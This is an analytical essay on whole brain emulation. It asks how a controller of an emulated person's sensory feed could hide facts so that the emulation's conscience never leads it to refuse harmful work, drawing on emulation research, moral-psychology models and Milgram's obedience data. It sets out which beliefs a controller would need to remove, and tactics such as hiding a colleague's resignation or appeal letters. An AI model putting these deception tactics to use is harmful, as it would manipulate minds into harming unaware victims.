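# Controlling what an emulated mind perceives so that its conscience is never engaged

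## What does it mean to control everything an emulated mind perceives?

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for copying a person's mind into software. Its proponents imagine scanning the person's brain in fine detail, building a computer model from the scan, and running the model so that it thinks and acts as the person would. The running software, called an emulation, would have the person's memories, skills, habits and scruples. No human emulation exists, and nobody is close to making one.

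An emulation would have no eyes or ears of its own, so every sight, sound and message would reach it through a program run by someone else. This controller might be a company, a state or a single administrator. A controller who wanted harmful work from a decent person could leave the person's character alone and hide whatever would make them object, which no employer or government has ever been able to do in full. Whether this would succeed depends partly on how people behave when others hide information from them, for which there is evidence from experiments and a long history. It also depends on how emulations would work, for which there are only arguments so far.

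### Scan, model, run

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides brain emulation into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model that has a body. Researchers record activity while the animal is alive, using microscopes to follow fluorescent markers of activity in thousands of neurons at once, or electrodes to detect electrical signals directly. They map the structure after death, because mapping destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which. Modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses, tune them until the model's activity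 matches the recordings, and run the model on a computer.

Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which would imitate the diarist's style and opinions well enough but, if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

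The diary model might print a refusal because the diarist wrote like a person who refuses things, whereas an emulation would refuse for the diarist's own reasons. Those reasons depend on what the emulation believes is going on, so a controller who manages its beliefs can influence whether its conscience leads it to refuse.

How far has the work got? This was the position in late 2025, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it:

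| Animal | Neurons (approx.) | Wiring map | Running models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | 136 modelled neurons drive a simulated body in a zigzag crawl |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Images of the whole brain, with correction of the tracing under way | Mostly single circuits, a few with a body |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Whole-brain models that predict responses in feeding and grooming |
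| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain | Patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain | Trials of whether computers can carry a network of that size |

The simulation in the human row does not copy any particular person's brain. It is a network of 86 billion simplified neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which one team ran on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors at 65 to 119 times slower than real time. No synapse-level map of a human brain exists, so the team estimated the connections from MRI and other coarse scans, which could not capture anybody's memories or scruples. Images of one human brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression, while the world's entire digital storage was roughly 16 zettabytes in 2025. Zanichelli and colleagues expect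 that recording every neuron in a living human brain will never be possible. Modellers would therefore have to work out how each neuron behaves from its structure, which nobody can yet do reliably even in small animals.

McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving human bodies and brains for possible revival. The respondents judged emulation the revival method most likely to arrive first. McKenzie and colleagues point out that none of the revival technologies exists yet and that practitioners are probably more hopeful than other scientists. Any statement about how an emulated worker would behave is therefore an extrapolation from biological people and needs a defence each time.

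### The loop between brain and world

A brain model with nothing attached to it does very little. Zanichelli and colleagues note that people and animals who lose sensation or movement develop deficits, which suggests that an emulation would need to interact continuously with an environment to stay stable. Its body can be robotic or simulated. Either way, software has to encode events such as light and sound into neural activity, and decode neural activity into movement or speech. Cochlear implants already encode sound for the brain. Researchers disagree about how closely the body must resemble the original. Some think a generic one would do, since people remain themselves after losing limbs and organs. Others suspect that a person's temperament and drives depend on the hormones and particular build of the original body.

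*How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the clearest example, a simulated fruit fly. Eon Systems, a start-up, connected an existing model of about 140,000 fly neurons, built from the connectome, to an existing model of a fly's body with 87 joints inside a physics engine. In each cycle, events in the virtual world activate particular sensory neurons, the brain model updates, and the program converts the activity of a few output neurons into commands for the body. The body's movement then changes what the fly senses next. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds.

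When virtual dust settles on the fly, the program activates the touch-sensitive neurons of the antennae, as real dust would. Activity spreads through the modelled wiring until it reaches a set of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. In living flies, activating these cells is enough to set off grooming. When the program detects that they are active, it starts a grooming routine. The forelegs brush the antennae, and the new state of the body goes back into the brain model on the next cycle.

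The dust is just a program activating the neurons for dust. The fly finds its food by taste cues that have no visible form, while the video shows viewers slices of banana. Eon gave the fly a visual system, but for now its signals hardly affect what the fly does. The same program thus gives viewers a picture and the brain model a different signal, and neither has to match anything outside the computer.

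A human emulation could take the fly's place, working as a clerk in a virtual office who reads a list of names and approves or rejects each one. The controller could step in at several points in the loop.

- Before anything reaches the clerk's senses, the controller decides what the scene contains: which names are on the list, what the heading says, who else is in the room.
- While the software encodes the scene as activity in the optic and auditory nerves, the controller can change the signal itself, so that a sentence loses a word or a voice loses its distress.
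- When the clerk presses a key, the controller decides what the key does. The clerk feels it go down. It might file a form or it might open a valve.
- On the next pass the controller composes the news of what happened.

The third of these is power over effects, which strictly speaking is separate from perception. But people learn what their actions did by looking, listening and being told, and an emulation receives all of that through the same software. The clerk could therefore be as wrong about what he has done as about what he has seen.

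An emulation that could see would need an encoder to turn scenes into the right neural activity. The encoder would work the same way whether a scene was real or made up, so a controller would need no further invention to show the emulation a false one. Creating a false scene that stays consistent for a working day is a separate problem. A robot body would make it harder, because someone would have to edit the cameras' video of a real street or hospital ward as it came in.

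The fly emulation is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported Eon's claim in March 2026, but the company's own account is more modest. Its engineers chose many of the links between brain and body by hand, the walking comes from routines that others had trained to copy real flies, and the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

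In August, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a sharper warning in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body. They fed signals from the fly's 148 body sensors into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor activity into commands for the fly's legs. The creature walked very realistically but, as Brunton and colleagues insist, was biologically meaningless, because the trained network did all the learning and a randomly connected "brain" would have worked just as well. The paper is a preprint, and its reviewers called the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for fuller analysis.

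The sphinx means that an emulated worker's lifelike conduct would not prove that the original person's reasons were producing it. Software could talk like a conscientious clerk while a trained interface produced most of its behavior. In that case there might be no conscience to deceive, and evidence about how people respond to concealment would not apply. The argument about hiding things from a decent person applies only to emulations in the strict sense.

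Newer maps may help narrow the gap between brain and body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* covers a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that traces how the fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body, which earlier maps left out. The map suggests that local circuits control much of the fly's behavior. If people are at all similar, a human emulation would need a more elaborate body model than a simple pair of eyes and hands, and the controller would be running that model too.

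### What perceptual control leaves alone

Perceptual control means controlling everything an emulation sees, hears and reads, without changing its motives or memories. The same hardware would also allow cruder interventions. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes altering the emulation software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects that most such experiments would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, though a few might make it more productive. Memory is easier to tamper with. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon mentions saving a copy of a person at a good moment and rebooting from disk if they later feel differently. She remarks that "Big Brother" could use this to keep someone's goals as they were.

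Perception deserves separate treatment partly because controlling it requires the least understanding of the brain. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts an emulation economy on the assumption that brains remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. Salamon likewise compared the brain to spaghetti code. A controller in Hanson's world could not find a scruple and remove it, but could withhold the facts that would trigger it. There is also better evidence about controlling perception, because people have long deceived their subordinates, whereas nobody has ever edited a conscience.

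Controlling perception and changing motives are not always easy to separate. Zanichelli and colleagues include hormones among the signals that a body model would have to supply, but a controller who turned down simulated adrenaline would be changing the emulation's mood without showing it anything, so this counts as changing motives. Perceptions can also change motives over time. Someone who lives for a year among invented events will remember them, and may come to care about the invented people. This still counts as perceptual control if the controller changed only what came in through the senses. In practice a controller would probably hold all of these powers at once, and could replace a clerk who learned the truth with a copy saved before then. Setting the other powers aside makes the controller's task harder than it might really be, but it isolates what deception can do unaided.

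### Why conscience matters here

In her talk, Salamon discussed whether emulations should come before artificial general intelligence. One attraction she gave was that "They have our values". We would know relatively well what to expect from them, whereas a mind designed from scratch might want almost anything. She qualified the point with a "maybe" and said it had downsides, while showing a picture of soldiers marching.

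If an emulation has a person's values, it should also have that person's capacity for refusal, which here means knowingly declining, stopping or sabotaging ordered work because it is wrong. This has some political importance because no ruler can personally guard the prisoners, drive the trucks and keep the files. Large crimes therefore need many people to go along, any of whom might refuse. A workforce of emulations with human consciences would seem to keep that check in place. But human values also include obedience, as the soldiers show, and many people go along knowing exactly what they are doing.

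Shulman shows how the check could fail without deception. A controller tests a saved emulation until its loyalties are clear, then copies it, billions of times if necessary, to staff a uniform army, bureaucracy and police force, perhaps with one copy for every resident. Fresh copies replace the old ones after a short period of work, before their views can drift. A ruler would then need only one willing person, instead of the cooperation of thousands of different people. Shulman says such a force could uphold either a liberal constitution or permanent totalitarianism.

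A controller has an obvious reason to hide things from an emulated mind when nobody willing has the right skills. This seems most likely early on. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to take people at the peak of their careers, which suggests a small stock of minds. A controller might have the only emulated virologist or air traffic planner and find that she objects to the work on principle. In Hanson's mature economy, where most wages go to copies of about a thousand people, a willing candidate would be easier to find and concealment would matter less. It would still help a controller who had to keep up appearances, since a staff of decent people who believe they are doing decent work is more presentable than a staff chosen for its lack of scruples.

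In every version, perceptual control makes a difference only with a worker who would refuse the job if they knew what it involved, but would do it if they didn't.

### Staged situations and virtual offices

Writers on emulation have touched on this question while discussing others. Shulman lists "staged situations", along with psychological testing and direct inspection of the software, as ways to learn what a copy is loyal to. He gives no details, but a tester could put a copy in a scene where it has the chance to betray its employer, let it believe the scene is real, and watch what it does. Since each copy starts from the same saved state, the tester could run the scene again with one thing changed, which is impossible with a biological recruit. Salamon describes something similar while showing a picture of the Panopticon, a prison design in which a guard can watch every inmate. She imagines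 testing and retesting a person from the same starting point, then placing them in carefully chosen roles, though she allows that moral objections might prevent it.

Hanson gives the fullest picture of ordinary working life. Most of his "ems" work in virtual offices plain enough not to distract them, and many are short-lived copies made for a task of an hour or so. They agree to spend some time in simulations that they can't tell from reality while inside. An em in an unusual situation therefore suspects that it may be in one of these simulations, which Hanson thinks makes it especially loyal and reliable. It is less clear whether this suspicion would also make ems humane. An em that suspects a test may behave well for the examiners, or it may decide that the people in front of it aren't real and that nothing it does to them matters.

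Hanson's ems have some defenses against deception. They can usually verify whom they are dealing with, and they keep recordings of their lives. He also expects convincing invented colleagues to be prohibitively expensive in most cases, because a colleague who can hold a conversation needs a mind behind it.

Shulman evidently saw that a feed can be false, since he has rival powers jointly inspect the sensory feeds of their shared monitoring teams, but neither he nor Salamon asks whether false feeds could get a good person to do harmful work. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately omit ethical questions. The gap is larger than it looks, because concealing a crime is different from staging a test. A test can take place entirely inside the invented scene and ends once the examiner has an answer, whereas harmful work has to affect the world outside. The names on the clerk's list must belong to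 real people, his approvals must take effect, and he must receive enough true information to do the job properly, even though some of it may be what would make him stop.

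## What must people know before they refuse an order?

To keep the clerk at his desk, a controller needs to know which information would make him leave. Three models of moral conduct help here, though their creators were not studying refusal. The psychologist James Rest wanted to explain why people who can tell right from wrong still fail to act on it. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked why witnesses to an emergency fail to help. Thomas Jones, who worked on business ethics, asked why some wrongs trouble people more than others. Together, the models suggest six beliefs that people usually hold when they refuse an order on grounds of conscience.

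### Noticing, judging and acting

Before Rest, researchers mostly studied how people reason about moral questions. *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007) reports that this reasoning explains only about 10 to 15% of the variation in moral behavior. Rest treated it as one of four components of moral behavior. Moral sensitivity is awareness of how one's actions affect others and of what else one could do. Moral judgment is deciding which action is most justified, moral motivation is commitment to that action, and moral character is carrying it through. Someone with good moral judgment may still do harm because they don't realize that anyone will get hurt.

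Researchers measure sensitivity to ethical issues by presenting a case without hinting that it raises any, then counting how many people notice. People miss many of them. In one experiment that Jordan reviews, viewers of a television story about a hit-and-run accident named, on average, fewer than two of the six parties with a stake in how it was reported. Dental students further into their training were better at spotting the ethical issues in a professional encounter, so knowing a trade seems to help. A controller who copied an experienced virologist would also copy her ability to notice ethical issues in her work.

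Jordan points out that nobody had shown that people must notice a moral problem before they can judge it, although this seems obvious. Moral sensitivity and moral judgment are only moderately related, and Rest and his colleagues thought that each influences the other.

Latané and Darley started from the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. Newspapers reported that neighbors had witnessed it without helping. According to EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, they proposed that a bystander must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, decide that it is their responsibility to act, know how to help, and then do it. In the best-known experiments, people helped less when they thought that others were present. This is good evidence that the presence of others weakens people's sense of responsibility, but it doesn't show that every helper goes through the five steps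 in order.

Other people also affect how someone interprets what they see. A Macmillan psychology textbook explains that when nobody in a group reacts, the members can take each other's inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong, and that they avoid this mistake if they talk to one another. Without falsifying any documents, a controller could exploit this by seating the clerk among colleagues who look untroubled and keep to themselves. Silent colleagues should also cost much less than the talking ones Hanson thought too expensive to invent.

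Rest's components do not distinguish between stealing office supplies and selling a dangerous product. *Putting the Pieces Back Together* (Moores, Smith and Limayem, 2018) explains that Jones wrote in 1991 to fill this gap. He argued that the issue has a "moral intensity" that affects all four components. This depends on how much harm the act does, how widely people agree that it is wrong, how likely the harm is, how soon it will come, how close the actor feels to the victims, and how concentrated the harm is on a few people rather than spread over many.

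Kusyk and Schwartz (2025), in *Moral Intensity*, sorted 125 empirical papers by what they found about each of these features. Only the size of the harm and social agreement had a consistent positive association with ethical decision-making. Likelihood, timing and concentration had a moderate association, and closeness to the victims had only a weak one. This fits poorly with the view that people do harm mainly because they are far from their victims. But much of this research uses written scenarios, in which no victim is physically close.

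Moores and colleagues also found that moral intensity, measured as a single quantity, strongly affected moral judgment, while recognising the case as a moral one made no significant difference. Perhaps people judge the facts without first deciding that the case is a moral one. If so, a controller would gain little by telling the clerk that the work raises no ethical questions while he can still see the facts.

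### Six beliefs

The entries below come from applying these models to a person ordered to do harm. Suppose the clerk's list names political dissidents, and police will take everyone he approves to a labor camp. If he knows this, he has a reason to refuse. Each entry below describes how he could lose that reason by losing one belief while the rest of the situation stays the same.

1. Someone is affected. If the clerk thinks that the names are invented entries for testing a database, he has nobody to protect. This belief is necessary, and it corresponds to Rest's sensitivity and to noticing in Latané and Darley's model.

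2. The effect is harm. The clerk may know that the people are real but think that his approval books them a medical check-up. This is also necessary, provided that "harm" includes wrongs such as reading someone's private letters, which may leave the victim no worse off.

3. The victim does not consent to it or deserve it. The clerk may know about the camp but think that the people on the list signed up for well-paid winter work there, or that a fair court convicted them of serious crimes. This belief makes refusal likelier without being necessary. Opponents of the death penalty refuse to take part in executing the guilty, and some doctors will not help a patient to die who asks them to.

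4. My act contributes. If the clerk thinks that the police already have their final list and that his copy is going into an archive, the arrests are no longer his doing. He must believe that he is taking part, but he need not believe that he makes a difference. A clerk who is sure that a colleague would approve the same names may still want nothing to do with it.

5. The order is not justified. The clerk may think that everyone on the list carries a deadly infection and that isolating them is the only way to stop an epidemic. He would then know that he was helping to imprison innocent people against their will, and could do it with a clear conscience. This belief is necessary, since a person who thinks an order right on balance has no moral reason to refuse it. Soldiers' legal duties also turn partly on how plainly unlawful an order is.

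6. I can refuse. The form may have a box for approval and no box for rejection, and it may not occur to the clerk that he could leave it blank. Rest included awareness of the alternatives in moral sensitivity, and Latané and Darley required a bystander to know what kind of help to give. Seeing some alternative is necessary. Thinking that refusal will be safe, or that it will work, only makes it likelier. An emulation might expect its controller to replace it with an earlier copy the moment it objected, and object anyway.

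People hold these beliefs when they refuse an order for a victim's sake. People also refuse orders that they don't think would hurt anybody, such as an order to salute a flag when their religion forbids it.

The beliefs that give someone a reason to refuse can be uncertain or even false. A nurse who suspects that a dose is lethal has a reason to withhold it until she has checked, even if she turns out to be wrong. A controller therefore has to keep the clerk's suspicions low as well as hide the facts from him. How low depends on the stakes. Many people would stop work over a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing someone, but hardly anyone would stop over the same chance of misfiling a form.

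Because several of these beliefs are necessary for refusal, a controller has to remove only one. The choice matters because the clerk needs some true information to do the job. To sort dissidents from everyone else, he may need their names, addresses and published opinions, and it would then be hard to persuade him that they don't exist. But he doesn't need the real reason for sorting them. He could do the same task with a false justification, and governments have always been able to supply those without controlling anyone's senses.

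A worker can also hold all six beliefs and still obey out of fear, habit, ambition or deference, as many of Stanley Milgram's volunteers did when an experimenter told them to give a protesting man what they believed were electric shocks. Judging that something is wrong and acting on that judgment seem to depend on partly different factors. In *Ethical Decision-Making in the Domain of Whistle-Blowing*, the features of a case that predicted whether observers judged misconduct unethical differed from those that predicted whether they intended to report it.

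All of this evidence comes from biological people. The list should also apply to emulations in the strict sense, since they would share the original person's reasons. But they might not form each belief as easily. An emulated clerk who knows that his senses run through software might doubt a true report of an atrocity, or a reassuring explanation, that an ordinary office worker would believe.

### Is knowing enough?

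Rest believed that no moral thinking is entirely free of feeling, and he counted an emotional response as part of noticing a moral problem. Jordan found that later researchers disagreed about this. Some kept the emotional response in their definition of moral sensitivity, some counted recognition alone, and others counted recognition and a sense that the issue is important. If people refuse because of what they know, a controller gains little by hiding the victims' faces from a clerk who knows there are victims. But if refusal depends on feeling, the clerk could know everything and still approve the list.

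Jordan's opening example looks like a case of knowledge without feeling. In the 1970s Ford sold a small car, the Pinto, whose gas tank ruptured and caught fire when another vehicle hit it from behind at more than 30 miles an hour. Dennis Gioia, a recall coordinator at Ford, reviewed the evidence, including detailed photographs of a burned-out Pinto in which several people had died, and voted against a recall. He later wrote that concern for people's safety used to wake him at night when he was new to the job, but that over time he came to consider their lives in a remote, dispassionate way. Jordan presents this as a failure to recognise a moral issue, but Gioia had the facts and had seen the pictures. His account is one man's recollection, but it counts against the idea that seeing the victims is enough to make someone act.

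More systematic evidence comes from research on charity. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to a particular person, usually shown with a name and a photograph, than to people who appear only as a statistic. A name and a photograph also give the donor information about the victim, so Small and Loewenstein tried to separate the effect of identification from the effect of information in *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (2003). Their subjects could compensate other people who lost money. Subjects were more willing to do so when the losers had already been determined than when they were about to be, although they learned nothing personal about the losers in either case.

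Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, compared donations to identified and statistical victims. The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%* gives the average donations as $2.38 for an identified victim, $1.14 for statistical victims and $1.43 for an identified victim presented with the statistics. Going by these averages, a controller could roughly halve people's concern by showing them statistics instead of an identified victim.

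Later work has given this result little support. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of .05, so identifying the victim accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping. The effect was reliable mainly in appeals with a single victim, or with features such as a photograph of a poor child or a victim who bore little responsibility for the need. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt, by Maier and others (2024), to repeat the experiments by Small and colleagues. The attempt failed, with an estimated effect of zero and a confidence interval that went no higher than 0.3% of the variation.

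Maier's team also reanalysed the studies that Lee and Feeley had collected, correcting for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, and the average correlation fell to .002. The statistics blog Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* warns that this type of correction can shrink estimates of real effects toward zero, so the figure doesn't prove that there is no effect. But other retests also cast doubt on the effect. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes a preprint by René Bekkers and colleagues that lists the effect among the findings that did not hold up. The preprint cites field experiments and a registered report, which is a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results.

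Identifying a victim does seem to change how people feel. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, ran five studies with 7,996 participants. In one, Americans imagined that a kindergarten was asking for money to buy Christmas presents for 20 poor children. Some read only the request, some also saw a photograph of a small girl, and some saw the photograph and read that Laura, aged four, went to the kindergarten and that her parents could barely pay for rent and food. The amounts people offered did not differ reliably between the groups. A separate sample read the same appeals and rated their emotions, and they did react more strongly to the identified child. In another study, about childhood cancer, a personal letter from parents produced stronger feelings but lower donations than a description of a hospital's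 work. All the donations were hypothetical, so people might behave differently with their own money.

Strong feeling can even turn people against a victim. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) combined the experiments on how observers respond to an innocent person's suffering. Observers sometimes criticize the victim's character, and this effect was larger in studies where the situation was real and vivid. A clerk who saw the camp for himself might conclude that the prisoners must have done something to deserve their treatment, and so lose one of the beliefs on the list.

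Nobody in the charity experiments was asked to hurt someone. A donor decides whether to relieve trouble that they did not cause, and a photograph in an appeal is much less vivid than a person screaming in the next room. This research gives little reason to expect that a name or a face would determine whether the clerk refuses. It doesn't show what he would do if he could see or hear suffering that he was causing.

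### Hidden facts and faint ones

A worker does not believe a fact that is hidden from him, but he does believe one that is only made faint. He seldom thinks about it, or feels little when he does, because it reaches him as a number or as part of a familiar routine. Anyone could tell the difference by asking him whether his work might be hurting people. Gioia could have answered that people had burned to death in the car, whereas a clerk who thought he was booking medical check-ups would sincerely say no.

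A worker who is only dimly aware of what is wrong with the work can still refuse to do it. If the controller has hidden a fact he needs in order to see the wrong, he cannot refuse on that ground, however decent he is. This follows from treating refusal as a knowing act. Whether the fact would stay hidden from an intelligent person for as long as the work lasted is a much harder, empirical question.

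Evidence about faint knowledge is therefore weak evidence about what people do when facts are hidden from them. The donors who read about Laura and those who read only about 20 children all knew that somebody was in need. If a photograph makes no difference to what they give, we have reason to doubt that removing photographs would turn decent people into willing accomplices, but no reason to doubt that they would do harm if they knew nothing about it.

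The same word can hide a fact or soften one already known. If the clerk reads "transfer" and pictures a move to another town, the word conceals the camp from him. If he knows that nobody returns from a transfer, it only makes the list easier to read. In an intermediate case, he may have learned in March that all transfers go north, and in June that the northern camp has stopped receiving food, but never connected the two. He does not know that he is sending people to starve, so the controller is safe for now. But the clerk could work it out from what he already knows, which would not be possible if he had never heard about the food.

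## What happens to refusal when people cannot see or hear the victim?

Unlike the charity experiments, which asked people to help a stranger, Stanley Milgram's shock experiments at Yale University in 1961 and 1962 asked people to hurt one. The experiments became famous for how many people obeyed. Over many repetitions, Milgram varied how much of the victim people could see and hear. The orders stayed much the same while the evidence of harm changed, which is roughly what perceptual control would allow.

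### Shocks through a wall

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes a version of the experiment with 40 men from around New Haven who had answered an advertisement for a study of memory. Each met a mild-mannered accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but was working for Milgram. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". In the next room, the experimenter strapped the learner into a chair and fixed an electrode to his wrist. The teacher then sat at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts and labelled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". He received a real 45-volt shock as a sample.

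The teacher tested the learner's memory for pairs of words and, after each wrong answer, pressed the next higher shock switch. No current reached the learner, who followed a script. When a teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four prods in a fixed order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended. Milgram counted a teacher as fully obedient only if he reached 450 volts.

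Other versions brought the learner closer or had someone else operate the switch. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) gives the counts from Milgram's original records. The figure for the pilot, a trial run before the main series, comes from a textbook table, Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*.

| What the teacher heard, saw or did | Went to 450 volts |
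|---|---|
| No sound from the learner at any point (pilot) | 100% |
| Pounding on the wall at 300 and 315 volts, then silence | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Cries and protests from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Cries and protests from the next room, but someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

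Half of the fall in obedience from 100% to 30% came at the first step, between a learner who made no sound and one who pounded on the wall twice. Replacing the pounding with a voice did not change the total.

The pilot result is the least well supported in the table. Scientific American's *Culture of Shock*, by the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam, says only that "almost every teacher" continued to the maximum shock, and neither source gives the number of people. The Psychologist reports Nestar Russell's finding that Milgram used pilots to adjust his procedure by trial and error until the first official experiment produced high obedience. The pilot may therefore differ from the main series in other ways besides the learner's silence.

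The wall-pounding experiment gives better evidence about silence, because the teacher heard nothing from the next room during the first 19 shocks. None of the 40 men stopped in that time, although the labels had reached "Intense Shock" and every man had felt a 45-volt shock himself. The learner first pounded on the wall after the 300-volt shock, and five men refused to continue. He pounded again after the next shock, and four more stopped. He made no other sounds, and only five more men refused during the rest of the experiment.

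*Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) reports when participants stopped in a version of the experiment where the learner complained aloud. Of the 40 participants, 14 refused to continue, the same number as when the learner was silent, but ten of them did so before the 300-volt switch. The silence thus delayed refusal without reducing how many people eventually refused. If a controller's concealment failed late in a job, as many workers might refuse as if nothing had been hidden, but they would have done more of the work by then.

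The teachers in the silent stretch knew that a man was in the chair, but they had no sign that he was suffering badly or had changed his mind about taking part. They were still sure of one of the six beliefs, that someone was affected, but had less reason to hold two others, that the harm was serious and that the victim did not consent to it.

### Signs of pain and demands to stop

In the voice experiments the learner grunts, cries out and eventually screams. He first demands that the experimenter let him go at 150 volts. If people refuse because of his pain, refusals should become more common as the pain grows. If they refuse mainly out of respect for his wish to leave, refusals should cluster at 150 volts.

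Refusals cluster at 150 volts. Six of the 14 in Milgram's 1965 table come at that switch, and no other switch has more than two. Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, combined eight of the experiments and found that refusal was most likely at 150 volts in every one. Experiments with less obedience overall had more refusals at 150 volts, a pattern found at no other switch. The learner's escalating expressions of pain were not associated with refusal. Packer concludes that those who stopped thought the learner's right to end the experiment overrode the experimenter's orders.

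Some of Milgram's other results fit this reading. In one version the learner agreed to take part only if he could leave when he wanted, and 16 of 40 teachers obeyed fully, compared with 25 in the ordinary voice version. In three others he mentioned heart trouble beforehand. Haslam and colleagues found that this had no effect on obedience once they allowed for other differences, though it ought to make the shocks more alarming. When Milgram described the experiment to 20 undergraduates and asked when a person ought to stop, their median answer was 150 volts.

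The clustering makes the case look stronger than it is. The demand at 150 volts is also the learner's first vehement protest, so the people most easily moved by suffering would leave then too. Only people who have already ignored one strong reason to stop hear the later screams. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, notes that 79% of Milgram's subjects who went past this point continued to the end. He therefore stopped his own replication, which had 70 adults, at 150 volts, and found obedience only slightly lower than Milgram had. In the wall-pounding experiment, nine men stopped right after hearing the learner pound, though he never spoke and the pounding could have meant either "let me out" or "this hurts".

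To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to compare a learner who screams without asking to leave with one who calmly asks to leave. None of the conditions that Haslam and colleagues list makes this comparison. The learner's authority does have a limit, because all 20 teachers stopped when the learner urged them to go on and the experimenter told them to stop. People may treat a demand to be released as protecting the victim without thinking that the victim is in charge.

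If Packer is right, a controller who wanted the clerk to keep approving names would worry more about letters of appeal than about photographs of the camp. Removing a letter from a file is also much easier than editing a scene. But the appeals may contain facts that the clerk needs to sort the names correctly, and a file with no objections might look odd to an experienced official.

### All the conditions together

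Milgram ran his conditions one after another, mostly with 40 people each, and changed whatever interested him at the time. Haslam and colleagues pooled the 21 conditions in which obedience meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) went that far. The researchers coded each condition for 14 features, such as how close the learner was, and used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature contributed to obedience when the others stayed fixed.

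Eight features affected obedience. It fell as the learner came closer and when he was a friend or relative of the teacher, in which case only 3 of 20 people went to the end. It rose when someone else pressed the switch. The features of the relationship between teacher and learner predicted obedience about as well as those of the experimenter, so concealing the victim changes only some of the factors that affect obedience.

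In one of Milgram's conditions, the teacher read out the word pairs while a confederate gave the shocks. The teacher heard the learner's protests and knew that his own work kept the session going, but 37 of 40 continued. That is close to the figure for a silent learner, even without concealment. The condition does not test indirectness alone, since the teacher also saw the confederate obey. But the clerk's job is very similar, because he reads names while other people make the arrests. A controller might therefore get most of what concealment offers by leaving the rest of the work to someone else.

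Colleagues' behavior also had a large effect. In Milgram's experiment on group pressure, two apparent volunteers sat beside the real one. The first walked away from the machine after the 150-volt shock and the second after 210 volts. Only 4 of 40 real volunteers then obeyed to the end, compared with 26 of 40 without the rebels, a bigger drop than Milgram got by putting the learner in the same room. When the two companions obeyed instead, the number who obeyed to the end rose only from 26 to 29. Most of those who defied the experimenter after seeing the rebels denied that the example had been decisive, but one admitted, "The thought of stopping didn't enter my mind until it was put there". Until then he had lacked the sixth belief, that he could refuse. On these numbers, a controller who could hide only one thing from the clerk should probably hide a colleague's resignation.

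Most volunteers did little harm unless ordered to. When they could choose the shock level themselves, one of 40 went to 450 volts, and the average maximum was 82.5 volts, compared with 368 under orders. When the experimenter gave his instructions and left, 9 of 40 went to 450 volts. Besides hiding the victim, an emulation's controller could therefore increase obedience by keeping a supervisor, or the appearance of one, in the room at all times.

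Comparisons across Milgram's conditions are open to a serious objection. He did not assign people at random between the different arrangements of the room, and recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four prods. A newer experiment deals with the first of these problems. According to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024), a news release from SWPS University in Poland, Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb randomly assigned 160 people to four seating plans and ended each session at 150 volts. With the learner in the same room, 57 of 80 people followed every instruction; with the learner elsewhere, 70 of 80 did. The experimenter's presence mattered too. With him in the room 69 of 80 obeyed fully, and with him absent 59 of 80. (These two pairs of numbers imply totals that differ by one, so one of them contains a slip.)

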